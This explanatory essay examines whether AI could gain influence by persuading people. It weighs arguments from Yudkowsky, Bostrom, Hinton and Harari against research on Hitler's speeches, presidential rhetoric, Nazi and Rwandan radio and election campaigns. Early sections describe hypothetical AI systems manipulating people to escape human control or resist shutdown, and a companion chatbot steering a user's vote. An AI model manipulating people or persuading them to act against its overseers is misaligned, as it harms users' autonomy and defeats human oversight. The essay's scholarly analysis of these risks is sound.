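# Could AI gain influence over people by persuading them? Leaders, propaganda, targeted messages and the evidence

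## What is the argument that AI could gain influence by persuading people?

AI persuasion means changing what people believe, prefer or do through AI-generated communication, usually text from a chatbot. Campaigns, companies and governments could use it to win over voters or customers. As Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, an AI system that had escaped human control might also convince people to act on its behalf before it could act in the world by itself.

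Both worries rest on an argument with two strands, the first of which is historical. Rulers, generals and founders of movements have led millions of people, though they were rarely much stronger than their followers. They spoke, wrote and gave orders, and others did the physical work. An AI can also speak, write and give orders, so lacking a body need not stop it from gaining influence. The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* puts this most bluntly, arguing that if a powerful historical figure could do it, so could an artificial superintelligence.

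The other strand of the argument concerns personal data. Unlike an orator, who gives the whole crowd one speech, an AI can write a different message for each person, and it may have that person's purchases, posts and past conversations to draw on. This might make it more persuasive than any orator.

### The premises

The argument from leaders:

1. Leaders have moved millions of people with words and not with their own strength.
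2. Skill with words is a product of the brain, and a machine could have as much of it as any leader.

So a machine that can only communicate could move millions of people.

The argument from data:

3. A message persuades better when it fits the person who receives it.
4. Machines hold data on each person and can fit a message to each one, on a scale that no leader could manage.

So a machine could persuade better than any leader has.

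The step from persuasion to power:

5. The opinions that a machine changes stay changed, and people act on them.
6. When enough people act as the machine urges, the machine or its owner gains power.

People often leave the last two premises unstated, that opinions turn into action and action into power, perhaps because both hold for the great leaders they use as examples. Nobody calls someone a great leader if their speeches changed no one's conduct. Choosing great leaders as examples therefore leaves out the gifted speakers who never gained power.

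One strand could also fail without the other. If fitting messages to people added nothing, a machine might still match a great orator and hold a million conversations at once. Premise 2 is about what a machine *could* do, so successes count for more than failures. A chatbot that persuades as well as a skilled human goes a long way to establish the premise, but one that fails doesn't rule out that another could succeed.

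### Who has made the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, has for years made the point about the brain to people who think of intelligence as book learning. *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, restates it in a supplement to the book he wrote with Nate Soares. It argues that charisma results from processes in the brain, just as engineering skill does, so "artificial intelligence" in the full sense includes an orator's power to move a crowd to tears.

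In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the ability to persuade people "social manipulation". It is one of six "superpowers" that he thinks would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, says an AI could use it to escape human control, get support and encourage the courses of action it wants. The guide also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to compare to a human as a human does to a mouse, but Davis asks what would follow if the comparison were more like an elephant to a mouse.

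Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, told a conference in May 2023 that if machines could not pull levers themselves, "they can certainly get us to pull levers", as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. That October, in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), an interviewer asked him why people could not simply switch off a malevolent system. He replied that such systems would be very good at convincing people because they would have learned from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli.

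The historian Yuval Noah Harari relied more on the argument from data in his April 2023 essay *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*. He wrote that a person who debates a bot wastes the effort, while the bot can hone its messages until they have a good chance of working. He also argued that machines can now form intimate relationships with millions of people, and that intimacy is the most efficient weapon in a political battle.

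*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes how the two might combine. Someone watches an election debate and then messages a companion chatbot that acts as their romantic partner. Unlike a television advertisement, the chatbot can ask what the user thought of the debate and steer the conversation towards doubts about one candidate, choosing those most likely to sway that user.

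Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, posted on 25 October 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence"; the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. Altman did not define superhuman persuasion. In the sense that researchers can test, it means persuading better than the most skilled humans under the same conditions, a much weaker ability than being able to talk anyone into anything. Elon Musk seems to have had the stronger ability in mind in October 2026, when he wrote, in a post that Tadepalli quotes, that super-persuasive machines would "one-shot" many people and perhaps himself.

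AI could gain influence this way without having any goals of its own. According to the notes to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman worries more about accidental persuasion by AI than about a deliberate takeover. In one well-known case, in 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and he went public with the claim. Burtell and Woodside point out that Google did not intend to convince him. There are also commercial motives for deliberate persuasion. Beth Barnes's report *Risks from AI persuasion* describes persuasion and manipulation as a natural and profitable use of AI models that developers can easily train for.

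### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Hinton spoke of manipulation and Altman of persuasion. The two terms have similar meanings in this debate, but people have a defence against persuasion that they may lack against manipulation.

A woman who wants her elderly father to stop driving could persuade, manipulate or coerce him. If she shows him the optician's letter and the dents in both bumpers, and leaves the decision to him, she is persuading him. He can read the letter, find it unconvincing and keep his keys. If she falsely tells him that his insurer has cancelled the policy, she is manipulating him. He still decides, but on the basis of something she made up to influence him. She could also manipulate him without lying, for example by raising the matter on the night of a friend's funeral because she knows he will agree to anything then. If she tells him he won't see his grandchildren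 until he hands over the keys, she is coercing him. He may understand the situation perfectly and believe nothing new about his driving, but she has made the consequences of refusing worse.

Persuasion changes what someone believes, prefers or does through communication that they can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses or subverts the person's judgment, by deceit or by exploiting a weakness. Coercion uses force or threats and doesn't interfere with the person's judgment. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation in much the same way and notes that people often conflate them.

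Researchers who measure persuasion mostly use a looser definition. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2010), a review of evidence on how messages affect consumers, voters, donors and investors, excludes coercion and payment, such as the daughter's offer to cover her father's taxi fares. It includes any message sent to a receiver by someone with an interest in the outcome, whether or not the message informs. Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion by its result alone, as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. The lie about the insurer counts under either definition. A study that reports how many people a message persuaded usually counts everyone whose answer changed, including those who were swayed by a false claim, so the reader has to look at the messages to learn how much of the effect was manipulation.

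### Opinions, decisions and power

People who say that AI will influence us may mean that it can shift opinions, that it can steer decisions, or that it can gain power. People often present evidence for one of these claims as if it settled the others.

Burtell and Woodside expect the more dangerous effects of AI persuasion to come from changed attitudes rather than changed opinions, because attitudes are closer to what people do. They borrow the distinction from the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues, who define an opinion as the answer a person usually gives to a question and an attitude as an inclination to approach or avoid something. Questionnaires most directly measure opinions, which can change without changing behavior. For example, a voter whose liking for a candidate rises from 30 to 38 on a 100-point scale will very likely still vote for the other candidate.

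AI can also influence people's decisions without changing their opinions. Someone who asks a chatbot to suggest a hotel and books the first one listed has let the chatbot choose, and may have no opinion about hotels before or after.

Power is a further step, because it means getting people to do what one wants repeatedly and against opposition. Advertising has sold a great deal of soap without giving soap makers power over anything else. As *Superintelligence 8* explains, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of the world. A machine that out-argues every individual human would not meet that standard if rival campaigns, newspapers and other machines together could answer it.

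### How researchers measure persuasion

To test whether a chatbot can persuade people to support a new tram line, researchers assign half of them by lottery to a treatment group, which talks to the chatbot about trams, and half to a control group, which does not. If people chose for themselves, those who already liked trams would be more willing to spend ten minutes discussing them, so higher support among those who talked to the chatbot would show little about its effect. With enough people, the lottery makes the two groups alike in everything else, known and unknown, apart from small chance differences whose likely size statisticians can calculate. If average support is then 60 points out of 100 in the treatment group and 55 in the control group, the treatment effect is 5 points.

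The treatment effect is an average, and quite different changes can produce the same one. An average shift of 5 points could mean that everyone moved by 5 points, that one person in ten moved by 50 and the rest did not move, or that the chatbot persuaded many people to support the tram but annoyed some others into opposing it.

Studies also use different scales, which makes raw points hard to compare. Researchers usually deal with this by dividing the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are. To calculate it, they square each answer's distance from the average, average the squares and take the square root. For answers of 20, 50 and 80, the average is 50, the squared distances are 900, 0 and 900, and the standard deviation is about 24.5. If the answers about trams had a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 5 points would be 0.2 standard deviations.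 The same 5 points would be a larger number of standard deviations if people already agreed closely, so it is useful to look at both figures.

For outcomes that people either do or do not do, such as voting or donating, economists often report a persuasion rate. Among the people whom a message reached and who were not already doing what it asked, this is the share who changed their behaviour. DellaVigna and Gentzkow write it as

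f = (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

and multiply by 100 to get a percentage. The symbols are:

- f, the persuasion rate;
- yT and yC, the shares of the treatment group and the control group who do what the message asks;
- eT and eC, the shares of each group who receive the message;
- y0, the share who would do it if there were no message at all.

The exposure terms are there because, in real campaigns, some people never open the leaflet and some people in the control group see a neighbour's copy.

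In an invented example, 80% of the treatment group and 20% of the control group see a leaflet, and support is 33% in the treatment group and 30% in the control group. The gap in support is 3 percentage points and the gap in exposure is 60, so the first fraction is 0.03/0.60, or 0.05. The control group's 30% includes a few people whom the leaflet won over. Subtracting them gives y0 = 0.30 − 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.29. Then f is 0.05/(1 − 0.29), or about 7%.

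Out of every 1,000 people, 290 would support the proposal without seeing the leaflet and 710 would not. In the treatment group, 568 of those 710 see the leaflet and 7% of them, or 40 people, change sides, which makes 330 supporters. In the control group, 142 of the 710 see it and 7%, or 10 people, change sides, which makes 300.

A persuasion rate doesn't measure how many people a message reaches. If only 2% of the public ever saw that leaflet, it would raise support by a tenth of a percentage point, although its persuasion rate would still be 7%. It is just as easy to mistake a small overall effect for weak persuasion. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the hypothetical example of a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point. If it reached only 10% of voters, and 80% of them were going to vote anyway, its persuasion rate is 50%. For claims about AI, the more important mistake is to assume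 that a high persuasion rate means a large overall effect, because researchers supply the audience in chatbot experiments.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow derive the measure by assuming that exposure is random and that the rate is constant, and they do not expect it to stay the same from one setting to another. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, a later paper on the statistics, defines the quantity most readers have in mind, which is the probability that someone who would not have acted without the message acts with it. The usual formula generally does not estimate that probability, and often overstates it. The leaflet example shows one way the formula can go wrong. The 3-point gap comes entirely from the six people in ten whose exposure depended on which group they were in. Dividing by 71% assumes that non-supporters are as common among those people as among everyone else. If 90% of those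 people were non-supporters, the rate among them would be 5.6%, not 7%.

### Which evidence can test which premise

No single kind of study can test all six premises. Historians study whether leaders moved people with words, and so do economists when they can find a natural experiment, in which an accident such as a hill blocking a radio signal exposed one town to a message but not its neighbour. These experiments can isolate the effect of a broadcast, but they cannot easily separate a leader's words from the police, money and party organisation that worked alongside them.

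Survey experiments, in which researchers recruit people, show them a message and question them, are well suited to testing whether a machine can persuade, especially when human persuaders do the same task in the same experiment. They can also test whether personalising a message helps, provided researchers compare it with a message the same machine produced without the personal data and keep everything else the same. Comparing it with no message isn't enough, because the message might have persuaded people without the personal data. Whether machines have enough useful data on most people is a separate question that depends on what records companies hold.

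Researchers check whether opinions stay changed by questioning the same participants again weeks or months later. They need a record of behaviour, such as a donation or a vote, to learn whether people act, and preferably a field experiment, in which people come across the message in daily life and are free to ignore it.

None of these methods can test the premise about power. An experiment changes what a few thousand people hear and leaves everything around them the same. But a machine or a party that was visibly gaining power by persuading people would face opponents who argued back, copied its methods or cut it off. The premise has to be judged less neatly, from the record of past campaigns and takeovers, from what happens when rival groups use the same tools in a real election, and from reasoning about who would resist and with what means.

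## How much of leaders' power came from their words?

Max Weber, a German sociologist of the early twentieth century, asked why people accept anyone's right to rule them. Some obey a king because their families have done so by tradition. Some obey an official because the law gives the official that power. Others obey a person they believe has extraordinary gifts, which Weber called charismatic authority. His examples included prophets, war heroes and demagogues.

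Charismatic leaders seem to show that words create power, because many of them began with little else. Jesus commanded no army and held no office. In 1919 Hitler was an unknown soldier. His talent for speaking in Munich beer halls made him valuable to a tiny party, and by 1933 he ruled Germany.

Weber's idea doesn't go quite that far, though. Charismatic authority depends on what followers believe about the leader, and a victory or a supposed miracle can create that belief as easily as a speech. Followers also tend to lose the belief when the leader stops succeeding. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, a study of national leaders and economic growth, Jones and Olken (2005) read Weber as giving individuals a large role only where bureaucracy and custom don't constrain them.

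### Hitler's speeches

The German authorities thought Hitler's speeches were dangerous. In March 1925, Bavaria banned him from speaking in public, and many other states followed. After Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927, he made 455 public appearances in six years, to crowds totaling at least 4.5 million. The Nazi party's share of the vote rose from less than 3% in 1928 to more than 37% in July 1932.

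Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tested whether Hitler's speeches won those votes. A "most likely case" is one where a theory predicts such a large effect that finding none counts heavily against the theory. If speeches can swing elections, Hitler's should have, because he campaigned far more than any of his rivals and had loudspeakers, a reputation as a brilliant speaker and, from April 1932, a chartered aeroplane. Much of the early research on campaigns looked instead at American presidential elections, in which both sides campaign hard and their efforts may cancel out.

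Hitler tended to speak in populous areas, and later in ones near an airfield, so comparing the places he visited with the rest of Germany would mislead. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated how likely he was to visit each of about 1,000 counties and towns before each election, using facts like these, earlier results and the speeches of Joseph Goebbels. They counted a county as visited if its main town lay within ten kilometres of a speech. They paired each visited county with an unvisited one that had been about equally likely to get a visit, and dropped those without a good match. They ruled out close neighbours as matches because people there could have travelled to hear him.

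Finally, they compared how much the vote had changed in the two counties in each pair. For example, if Nazi support rose from 18% to 30% of the electorate in the visited counties and from 16% to 27% in their partners, the rises would be 12 and 11 points, and the estimated effect of the speeches would be 1 point. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any lasting difference between the places, but it assumes that their votes would have changed by the same amount if Hitler had stayed away.

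Most of the estimated effects on the Nazi vote, the Communist vote and turnout were within one percentage point of zero, and chance could explain nearly all of them. The estimated effect on the Nazi vote was negative in July 1932, when the party made its greatest gain. Counties with three or more speeches did not clearly differ from those with one, and speeches to crowds of more than 20,000 seem to have won no more votes than speeches to crowds of less than 5,000.

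The exception was the second round of the presidential election in April 1932. Paul von Hindenburg, the sitting president, had won 49.5% in the first round to Hitler's 30.1%. He restricted campaigning to the last six days and did not campaign himself, while Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances. Hitler lost, but his speeches gained him one or two percentage points in the surrounding areas, according to *Hitler’s campaign appearances had little effect on election results*, the Hertie School's press release about the study.

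A comparison between places can only find an effect that stayed near the speech. If reports of the speeches had raised the Nazi vote equally all over Germany, visited and unvisited counties would have risen together and the estimate would have been zero. Selb and Munzert think such a wide effect unlikely, because the party's own newspaper had few readers and the publicly controlled media were hostile to Hitler. That deals with the press better than it deals with the party's own members, who could have come home from a rally and canvassed for months. Selb and Munzert accept that the speeches may have raised money and brought in recruits. Their study is strong evidence that a visit from Hitler did not convert large numbers of local voters. It is weaker evidence that the party could have done without his speeches. (Nazi radio after 1933 is a different matter, which the next section takes up.)

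### Presidents who go to the public

American presidents can speak to the whole country with the authority of their office. In *On Deaf Ears*, the political scientist George Edwards used hundreds of opinion polls to test whether this helps them win people over. He found that they usually can't change public opinion. Even great communicators usually fail to win support for their main proposals, according to the publisher's summary. Edwards thinks the main benefit of speaking is to shore up the support a president already has.

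Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Clinton and Health Care* (2012) explains that Edwards examined Ronald Reagan and Bill Clinton closely because they were hard cases for his thesis. Both were known as fine communicators and easily won re-election. Yet Reagan could not persuade the public to support aid to the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The Monkey Cage's *What Can Presidential Speeches Do?* (2011), drawing on another of Edwards's books, reports that Reagan also argued for more defence spending, but public support for further increases soon fell. Support for Clinton's economic plan was tepid both before and after he presented it on television in August 1993, according to the Pew Research Center.

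Polls like these measure the whole country, including people who didn't watch the speech. Opponents also reply within hours. A speech might therefore persuade many of its viewers but hardly change the national average, just as a leaflet with a high persuasion rate can have a small overall effect. Experiments can separate the effect on viewers from the change in national opinion, and some have found more persuasion than Edwards did. In *When the President Goes Public*, Tedin, Rottinghaus and Rodgers tested three of George W. Bush's speeches on Iraq and found that they could influence opinion on certain issues.

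The best evidence against Edwards's pessimism comes from Minozzi, Neblo and colleagues (2015), in *Field experiment evidence of substantive, attributional, and behavioral persuasion*. In 2006 they arranged 19 online meetings, each between one of 12 members of the House of Representatives and about 20 of their constituents. The constituents typed questions about immigration, and the politician answered live for 35 minutes. The researchers chose by lottery who received background reading and an invitation to a meeting, and who received only the reading.

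A week later, people who had attended because of the invitation were 14 points closer, on a 100-point scale, to their representative's view on whether illegal immigrants should have a path to citizenship. On the level of legal immigration, which the meetings barely touched, they had moved by only 3 points, which could be chance. Their trust in the representative rose by 12 points and their intention to vote for the representative by 14. After the election, the share who said they had done so was about 10 percentage points higher, but that difference could also be chance. A larger meeting with a senator in 2008 about the treatment of terrorism suspects also persuaded people.

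These effects are large, and they didn't come only from supporters of the politician's own party. But everyone in the study had said beforehand that they were willing to attend, the researchers paid them, and nobody from the other side was there to reply. They also met a real member of Congress who took their questions. The format is closer to a conversation with a chatbot than to a televised address, so the results suggest that Edwards's findings may understate what a machine could do by talking to people one at a time. The study can't separate the effect of what the politicians said from the effect of feeling flattered that someone important was listening.

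Presidents can also gain from a speech without changing anyone's mind. In July 1981, less than two days before the House was due to vote on his income tax cut, Reagan appealed to the public for it on television. The Democratic Speaker of the House had believed until then that his side was winning, according to Canes-Wrone (2001), but the House passed the cut. Canes-Wrone argues that presidents publicly promote proposals that are already popular but that Congress would not otherwise pass, and her analysis of budget policy supports this. If she is right, such speeches work by making members of Congress pay attention to opinions that voters already hold.

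### Following a leader without an argument

If someone buys a drill because her neighbour, an electrician, owns the same one, she has taken a cue. If she buys it because he explained why its motor lasts longer, she has been convinced by an argument. She could judge the argument no matter who made it, but the cue is useful only if she trusts him. Taking cues is reasonable, because few people have time to study a pension bill, and following a politician who usually agrees with them saves effort.

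Politicians normally give a cue and an argument together, which makes it hard to tell which one changed people's minds. Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, separated them with the help of eight Democratic state legislators in the American Midwest. The legislators wrote to constituents on official letterhead, taking positions the recipients had not previously agreed with. In the first study, a letter from one legislator raised the share of people who agreed with him a week later by about 6.5 percentage points, compared with no letter.

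The other seven legislators sent three versions of their letters. One took no position on any issue. Another stated a position but gave almost no reason for it, saying for example that a state pension plan would have a good effect on many residents' lives. The longest added proper arguments, such as that the state's existing fund for public employees was solvent and that fewer than half of Americans had any retirement savings. A telephone survey then asked people for their views, without mentioning the letters until the end.

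The short letter moved people 3.9 points towards the legislator's position and the long one moved them 2.2 points, on a scale where disagreement counts as 0, indecision as 50 and agreement as 100. The difference could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign that the arguments helped. Constituents also did not think less of a legislator for taking a position they opposed.

Arguments may still work. Broockman and Butler point out that some recipients may not have read the longer letter, and that the study may have been too small to detect a slight benefit. The longer letters may also have been dull. But the short letter shows that a leader can change opinions with hardly any argument.

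Donald Trump made an even better test possible, because he had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues during his 2016 campaign. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, could therefore keep the leader the same and reverse the message. One group gave their opinions without being told Trump's position. Others first read that he supported a policy, such as raising the minimum wage to over $10 an hour (an example quoted in BYU's *Does political party trump ideology?*). Those most likely to follow him, in either direction, were strong Republicans, people who approved of him, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics. Because they followed him in both directions, they must have been responding to his name rather than to an argument for either position.

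But a later experiment with the same design, *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, found that Republicans were less willing to follow Trump to a liberal position on issues that mattered to them personally.

In WashU's *Politicians have power to change voters’ minds, study shows* (2014), Butler said he would expect a president to have larger effects than little-known state legislators. He and Edwards could both be right, though they seem to disagree. Most people already know what the president thinks about the main issues, and a cue that attracts one party may put off the other, so national opinion hardly moves.

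Cues are a problem for the argument from leaders because they don't depend on skill with words. A machine could have written the legislators' short letters, but the letters worked because of who signed them. To get the same result, an AI would have to earn people's trust itself or speak through a human leader who already had it.

### Leaders who died in office

Leaders can matter a great deal for reasons that have little to do with persuasion. It is hard to measure how much they matter by comparing good years with bad ones, because a recession can be the cause of a leader's fall as well as the result of their policies. Jones and Olken avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of these deaths was close to random, so it was largely unrelated to the state of the economy.

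For each death, Jones and Olken compared the country's economic growth in the five years before with growth in the five years after. The changes were larger than the country's usual ups and downs. Growth rose after some deaths and fell after others, as one would expect if some of the leaders had been better than their successors and some worse. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year, a large effect for one person.

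The effect came from autocracies, where the estimate was 2.1 points and leaders mattered most if no political parties or legislature could restrain them. In democracies, where leaders depend much more on persuading people, leaders' deaths had no detectable effect, though there were too few cases to rule out a modest one.

China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and by 5.9% a year after he died. Mao had forced peasants into collective farms, and Deng Xiaoping, who came to power two years after Mao's death, moved the country towards markets. Mao's orders to collectivise villages worked because officials and soldiers would carry them out, and the same words from a village schoolteacher would have had no effect. Jones and Olken did not examine how the leaders in their study reached office, and eloquence may well have helped some of them get there.

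### Why famous leaders are poor evidence

Listing leaders who spoke well and gained power doesn't show that their speaking helped them, though this is the usual way to argue for the power of words. Suppose a country has 200 ambitious people who speak brilliantly, and three of them reach high office. If three out of another 200 ambitious people who speak badly also reach high office, speaking well made no difference. To find out whether it did, we have to count the failures in both groups, but historians seldom write biographies of people who failed.

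A leader's success also changes how people remember their speeches. Selb and Munzert complain that many historians infer how effective Hitler's speeches were from the Nazi party's rise at the polls, which assumes that the speeches won votes instead of testing whether they did. Leaders also credit their own speeches; a review of Edwards's book, also titled *On Deaf Ears* (2004), notes that Clinton's autobiography attributes many of his victories to rhetoric. Similarly, *Leader Value Added*, a paper published by the World Bank, observes that people use economic growth to justify the rule of Deng in China and Augusto Pinochet in Chile.

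The second fault is that other influences usually accompany speeches. Hitler was presumably about as good a speaker in 1928, when his party won less than 3% of the vote, as he was in 1932. By then Germany had mass unemployment, and many voters had given up on the established parties. The Nazis had also built up local branches across the country, and their paramilitaries beat up opponents. In 1930, turnout fell by an estimated 2.4 percentage points in places where Hitler had spoken, compared with similar places, and the Communists seem to have been the ones who lost votes. Selb and Munzert think violence around the rallies may have frightened people away from the polls. If so, a historian who saw the Communists decline wherever Hitler spoke might mistake the effect of his followers' violence for the effect of his speeches.

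Words could still have been decisive in combination with other causes. One or two percentage points made no difference to Hitler in April 1932 because he had been 19 points behind in the first round. But George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, so almost anything that won him votes there was decisive. Words may also have been necessary for the Nazis' rise, even if they weren't enough on their own. Unemployment might have helped some other party if the Nazis had not had a speaker who could fill a sports ground and send people home wanting to join.

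This reply is sound, and none of the studies above refutes it, but it limits what the examples can prove about AI. If eloquence gave leaders power only in combination with a crisis, a party and other people's trust, an AI as eloquent as they were would have only one of the things their power depended on.

Sometimes the decisive persuasion happens in private. The Nazis lost votes in the election of November 1932 and never won a majority in a free election. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 because a few conservative politicians, above all the former chancellor Franz von Papen, talked a reluctant President Hindenburg into appointing him. Papen was not a great orator, but Hindenburg trusted him, and the Nazis were by then the largest party in parliament.

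## What have propaganda and election campaigns been shown to change?

After the First World War, many educated people believed that propaganda could make a public think almost anything. Governments had used posters, films and atrocity stories to keep up support for the war, and it seemed to have worked. In a 1927 study of these efforts, the American political scientist Harold Lasswell counted propaganda among the most powerful instruments of the modern world. A year later Edward Bernays, a publicist who had worked for the American government during the war, wrote that the people who manipulate the public's habits and opinions are an invisible government that truly rules the country. Bernays made his living as a publicist, so he had reason to exaggerate. Later scholars nicknamed this belief in propaganda's power the "hypodermic needle" view, because it holds that the media inject ideas into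 a passive audience.

Neither man could measure what propaganda did. In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues tried to, by interviewing about 600 people in Erie County, Ohio, every month from May to November during the presidential race between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie. In *The People's Choice* (1944) they reported that only about 8% switched from one candidate to the other. About half already knew in May how they would vote in November. The people who followed the campaign most closely had usually already decided and mostly read and listened to their own side. The campaign reinforced existing views far more often than it changed them, and voters who did change were more likely to credit people they knew than the radio or the newspapers.

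But everyone in Erie County heard both campaigns, so Lazarsfeld had no control group. Many of Willkie's supporters might have drifted away if he had stopped campaigning, or the two sides might each have persuaded people and cancelled each other out. To measure a broadcast's effect, researchers need to compare people who heard it with similar people who could not.

### Radio stations and hills

Such people can sometimes be found behind hills that block a radio signal. Suppose two villages are 30 kilometres from the same transmitter, one on an open slope and the other behind a ridge. Both were settled before the station existed, so the settlers didn't choose between them based on reception. If the villages are otherwise alike, a later difference in their votes probably comes from the broadcasts. Economists estimate the signal in each place with the kind of software engineers use to plan transmitters,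 then compare places with good and bad reception. The method fails if the ridge affects votes in some other way, such as by making the village behind it poorer, so they adjust for differences like these.

*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) found that while the democratic government controlled radio news, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. After Hitler became chancellor, he used the stations to campaign for the election of 5 March 1933, the last in which other parties could compete. In the five weeks before that vote, radio increased Nazi support instead. It then helped the party enrol new members, and once the Nazis had secured their rule, their broadcasts led more ordinary citizens to denounce Jews to the authorities.

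The antisemitic broadcasts, which Goebbels controlled nationwide, worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism. Where antisemitism had historically been weak, they backfired, and places with better reception had fewer antisemitic acts.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The popular radio station RTLM, which Hutu hardliners had founded the year before, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to kill them.

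Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, compared how much of each village could receive the Rwandan radio station RTLM with how many people were later prosecuted for violence there. Where coverage was one standard deviation greater, 12 to 13% more people took part. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, made no difference. This suggests that RTLM's broadcasts caused the increase, rather than terrain or radio ownership.

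Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 of the 509,000 people prosecuted nationwide, or 10%, to the station. Most of its effect on the organised militias was indirect. RTLM added about 6,000 militia members in villages that could hear it and about 16,000 through its influence on neighbouring villages. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the broadcasts won over a few local leaders, who then went to nearby villages and recruited people face to face. Lazarsfeld had also noticed the importance of personal contact in Ohio.

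RTLM also told listeners that the new government would not punish anyone for killing Tutsis or taking their property. A man who hated Tutsis no more than before could learn from this that he was free to rob his neighbours. The information was true, and it mattered because the army and the militias backed it. Some of the 10% therefore reflects a change in what people could get away with, and the study can't separate this from a change in what they believed about Tutsis.

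Many writers had made far stronger claims about the station, most commonly nicknamed "radio machete". In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus objects that these claims resemble the "hypodermic needle" view of media, which decades of research on political communication have largely discredited. The killing happened nationwide, but the station probably did not reach the whole country. He compared four possible broadcast ranges with the dates when violence began in about two-thirds of Rwanda's communes. None matched well, and the killing started early in some of the most mountainous regions, where reception should have been poor. The court that convicted the station's founders listed about ten cases in which an attack followed a broadcast naming the person or place. Straus notes that even 200 such cases would be a tiny fraction of the total.

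He concludes that RTLM had a "marginal but real" effect, mostly by coordinating local elites and spurring on a small number of people. In a later version of the work, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), he still rejects the idea that radio was the main cause. This can be reconciled with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, because if 10% is right, nine out of ten perpetrators would have taken part without the station.

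Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, doubts the estimate because Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could receive RTLM, not whether they listened. Studies from Zambia and Kenya describe people taking radios to the fields, and Rwandan farmers often work on slopes with better reception than their homes. Rwandans also listened in bars and at neighbours' houses. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down to tell people what he had heard. His neighbours might be counted as unreached on a map of reception, even though he relayed the broadcasts to them.

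Danning also tested whether radio reception helps predict violence. Given two villages, Yanagizawa-Drott's statistical model picked the one with more participants 64.4% of the time. When Danning removed reception from the model, it picked correctly 64.5% of the time.

This test does less damage to the finding than it seems to. Villages differed enormously in how many people took part, so a real effect of 12% could easily be too small to improve the predictions. And if the errors in measuring who listened are random, they would normally make the effect look smaller than it was, and would not create one. A more worrying result, reported by Danning, is that another researcher analysed the data by commune, a larger unit, and found no significant link between reception and killing. The 10% figure is best treated as a rough estimate from disputed data.

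### A priest against a president

In the 1930s about 30 million Americans a week listened to the radio programme of Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Michigan. The programme mixed attacks on bankers with antisemitism and sympathy for fascism. Coughlin supported Roosevelt in 1932 but had turned against him by the 1936 election.

*Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang, 2021) found that Roosevelt did worse in places with more exposure to Coughlin's broadcasts. One standard deviation more exposure lowered Roosevelt's vote share by about two percentage points, according to sciencenews.dk's *Tianyi Wang*, which summarizes an earlier version of the paper. The effect was larger among Catholics and lasted after Coughlin left the air.

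In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Wang put Coughlin's persuasion rate at about 28%, meaning that more than a quarter of the listeners who would otherwise have voted for Roosevelt did not. Other studies of news media typically find rates of 6 to 20%, and one of Fox News found 11%. The rate depends on how many more people listened where the signal was better, which is hard to know for the 1930s, so the estimate of two percentage points is more reliable.

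Coughlin's example is better evidence than that of Goebbels or RTLM of what words can do on their own, because he could not punish anyone for ignoring him and Roosevelt was also an excellent broadcaster. Coughlin's influence over his audience had limits. Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states, and William Lemke, whom Coughlin backed, got less than 2% of the vote.

### Campaigns that hardly change votes

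Modern election campaigns look much weaker. Researchers test them by randomly choosing which voters the campaign will visit, phone or write to. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 such field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* and found that the average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. They then ran nine more experiments, which gave them about ten times as much statistical evidence on personal contact, and again found an average effect of zero.

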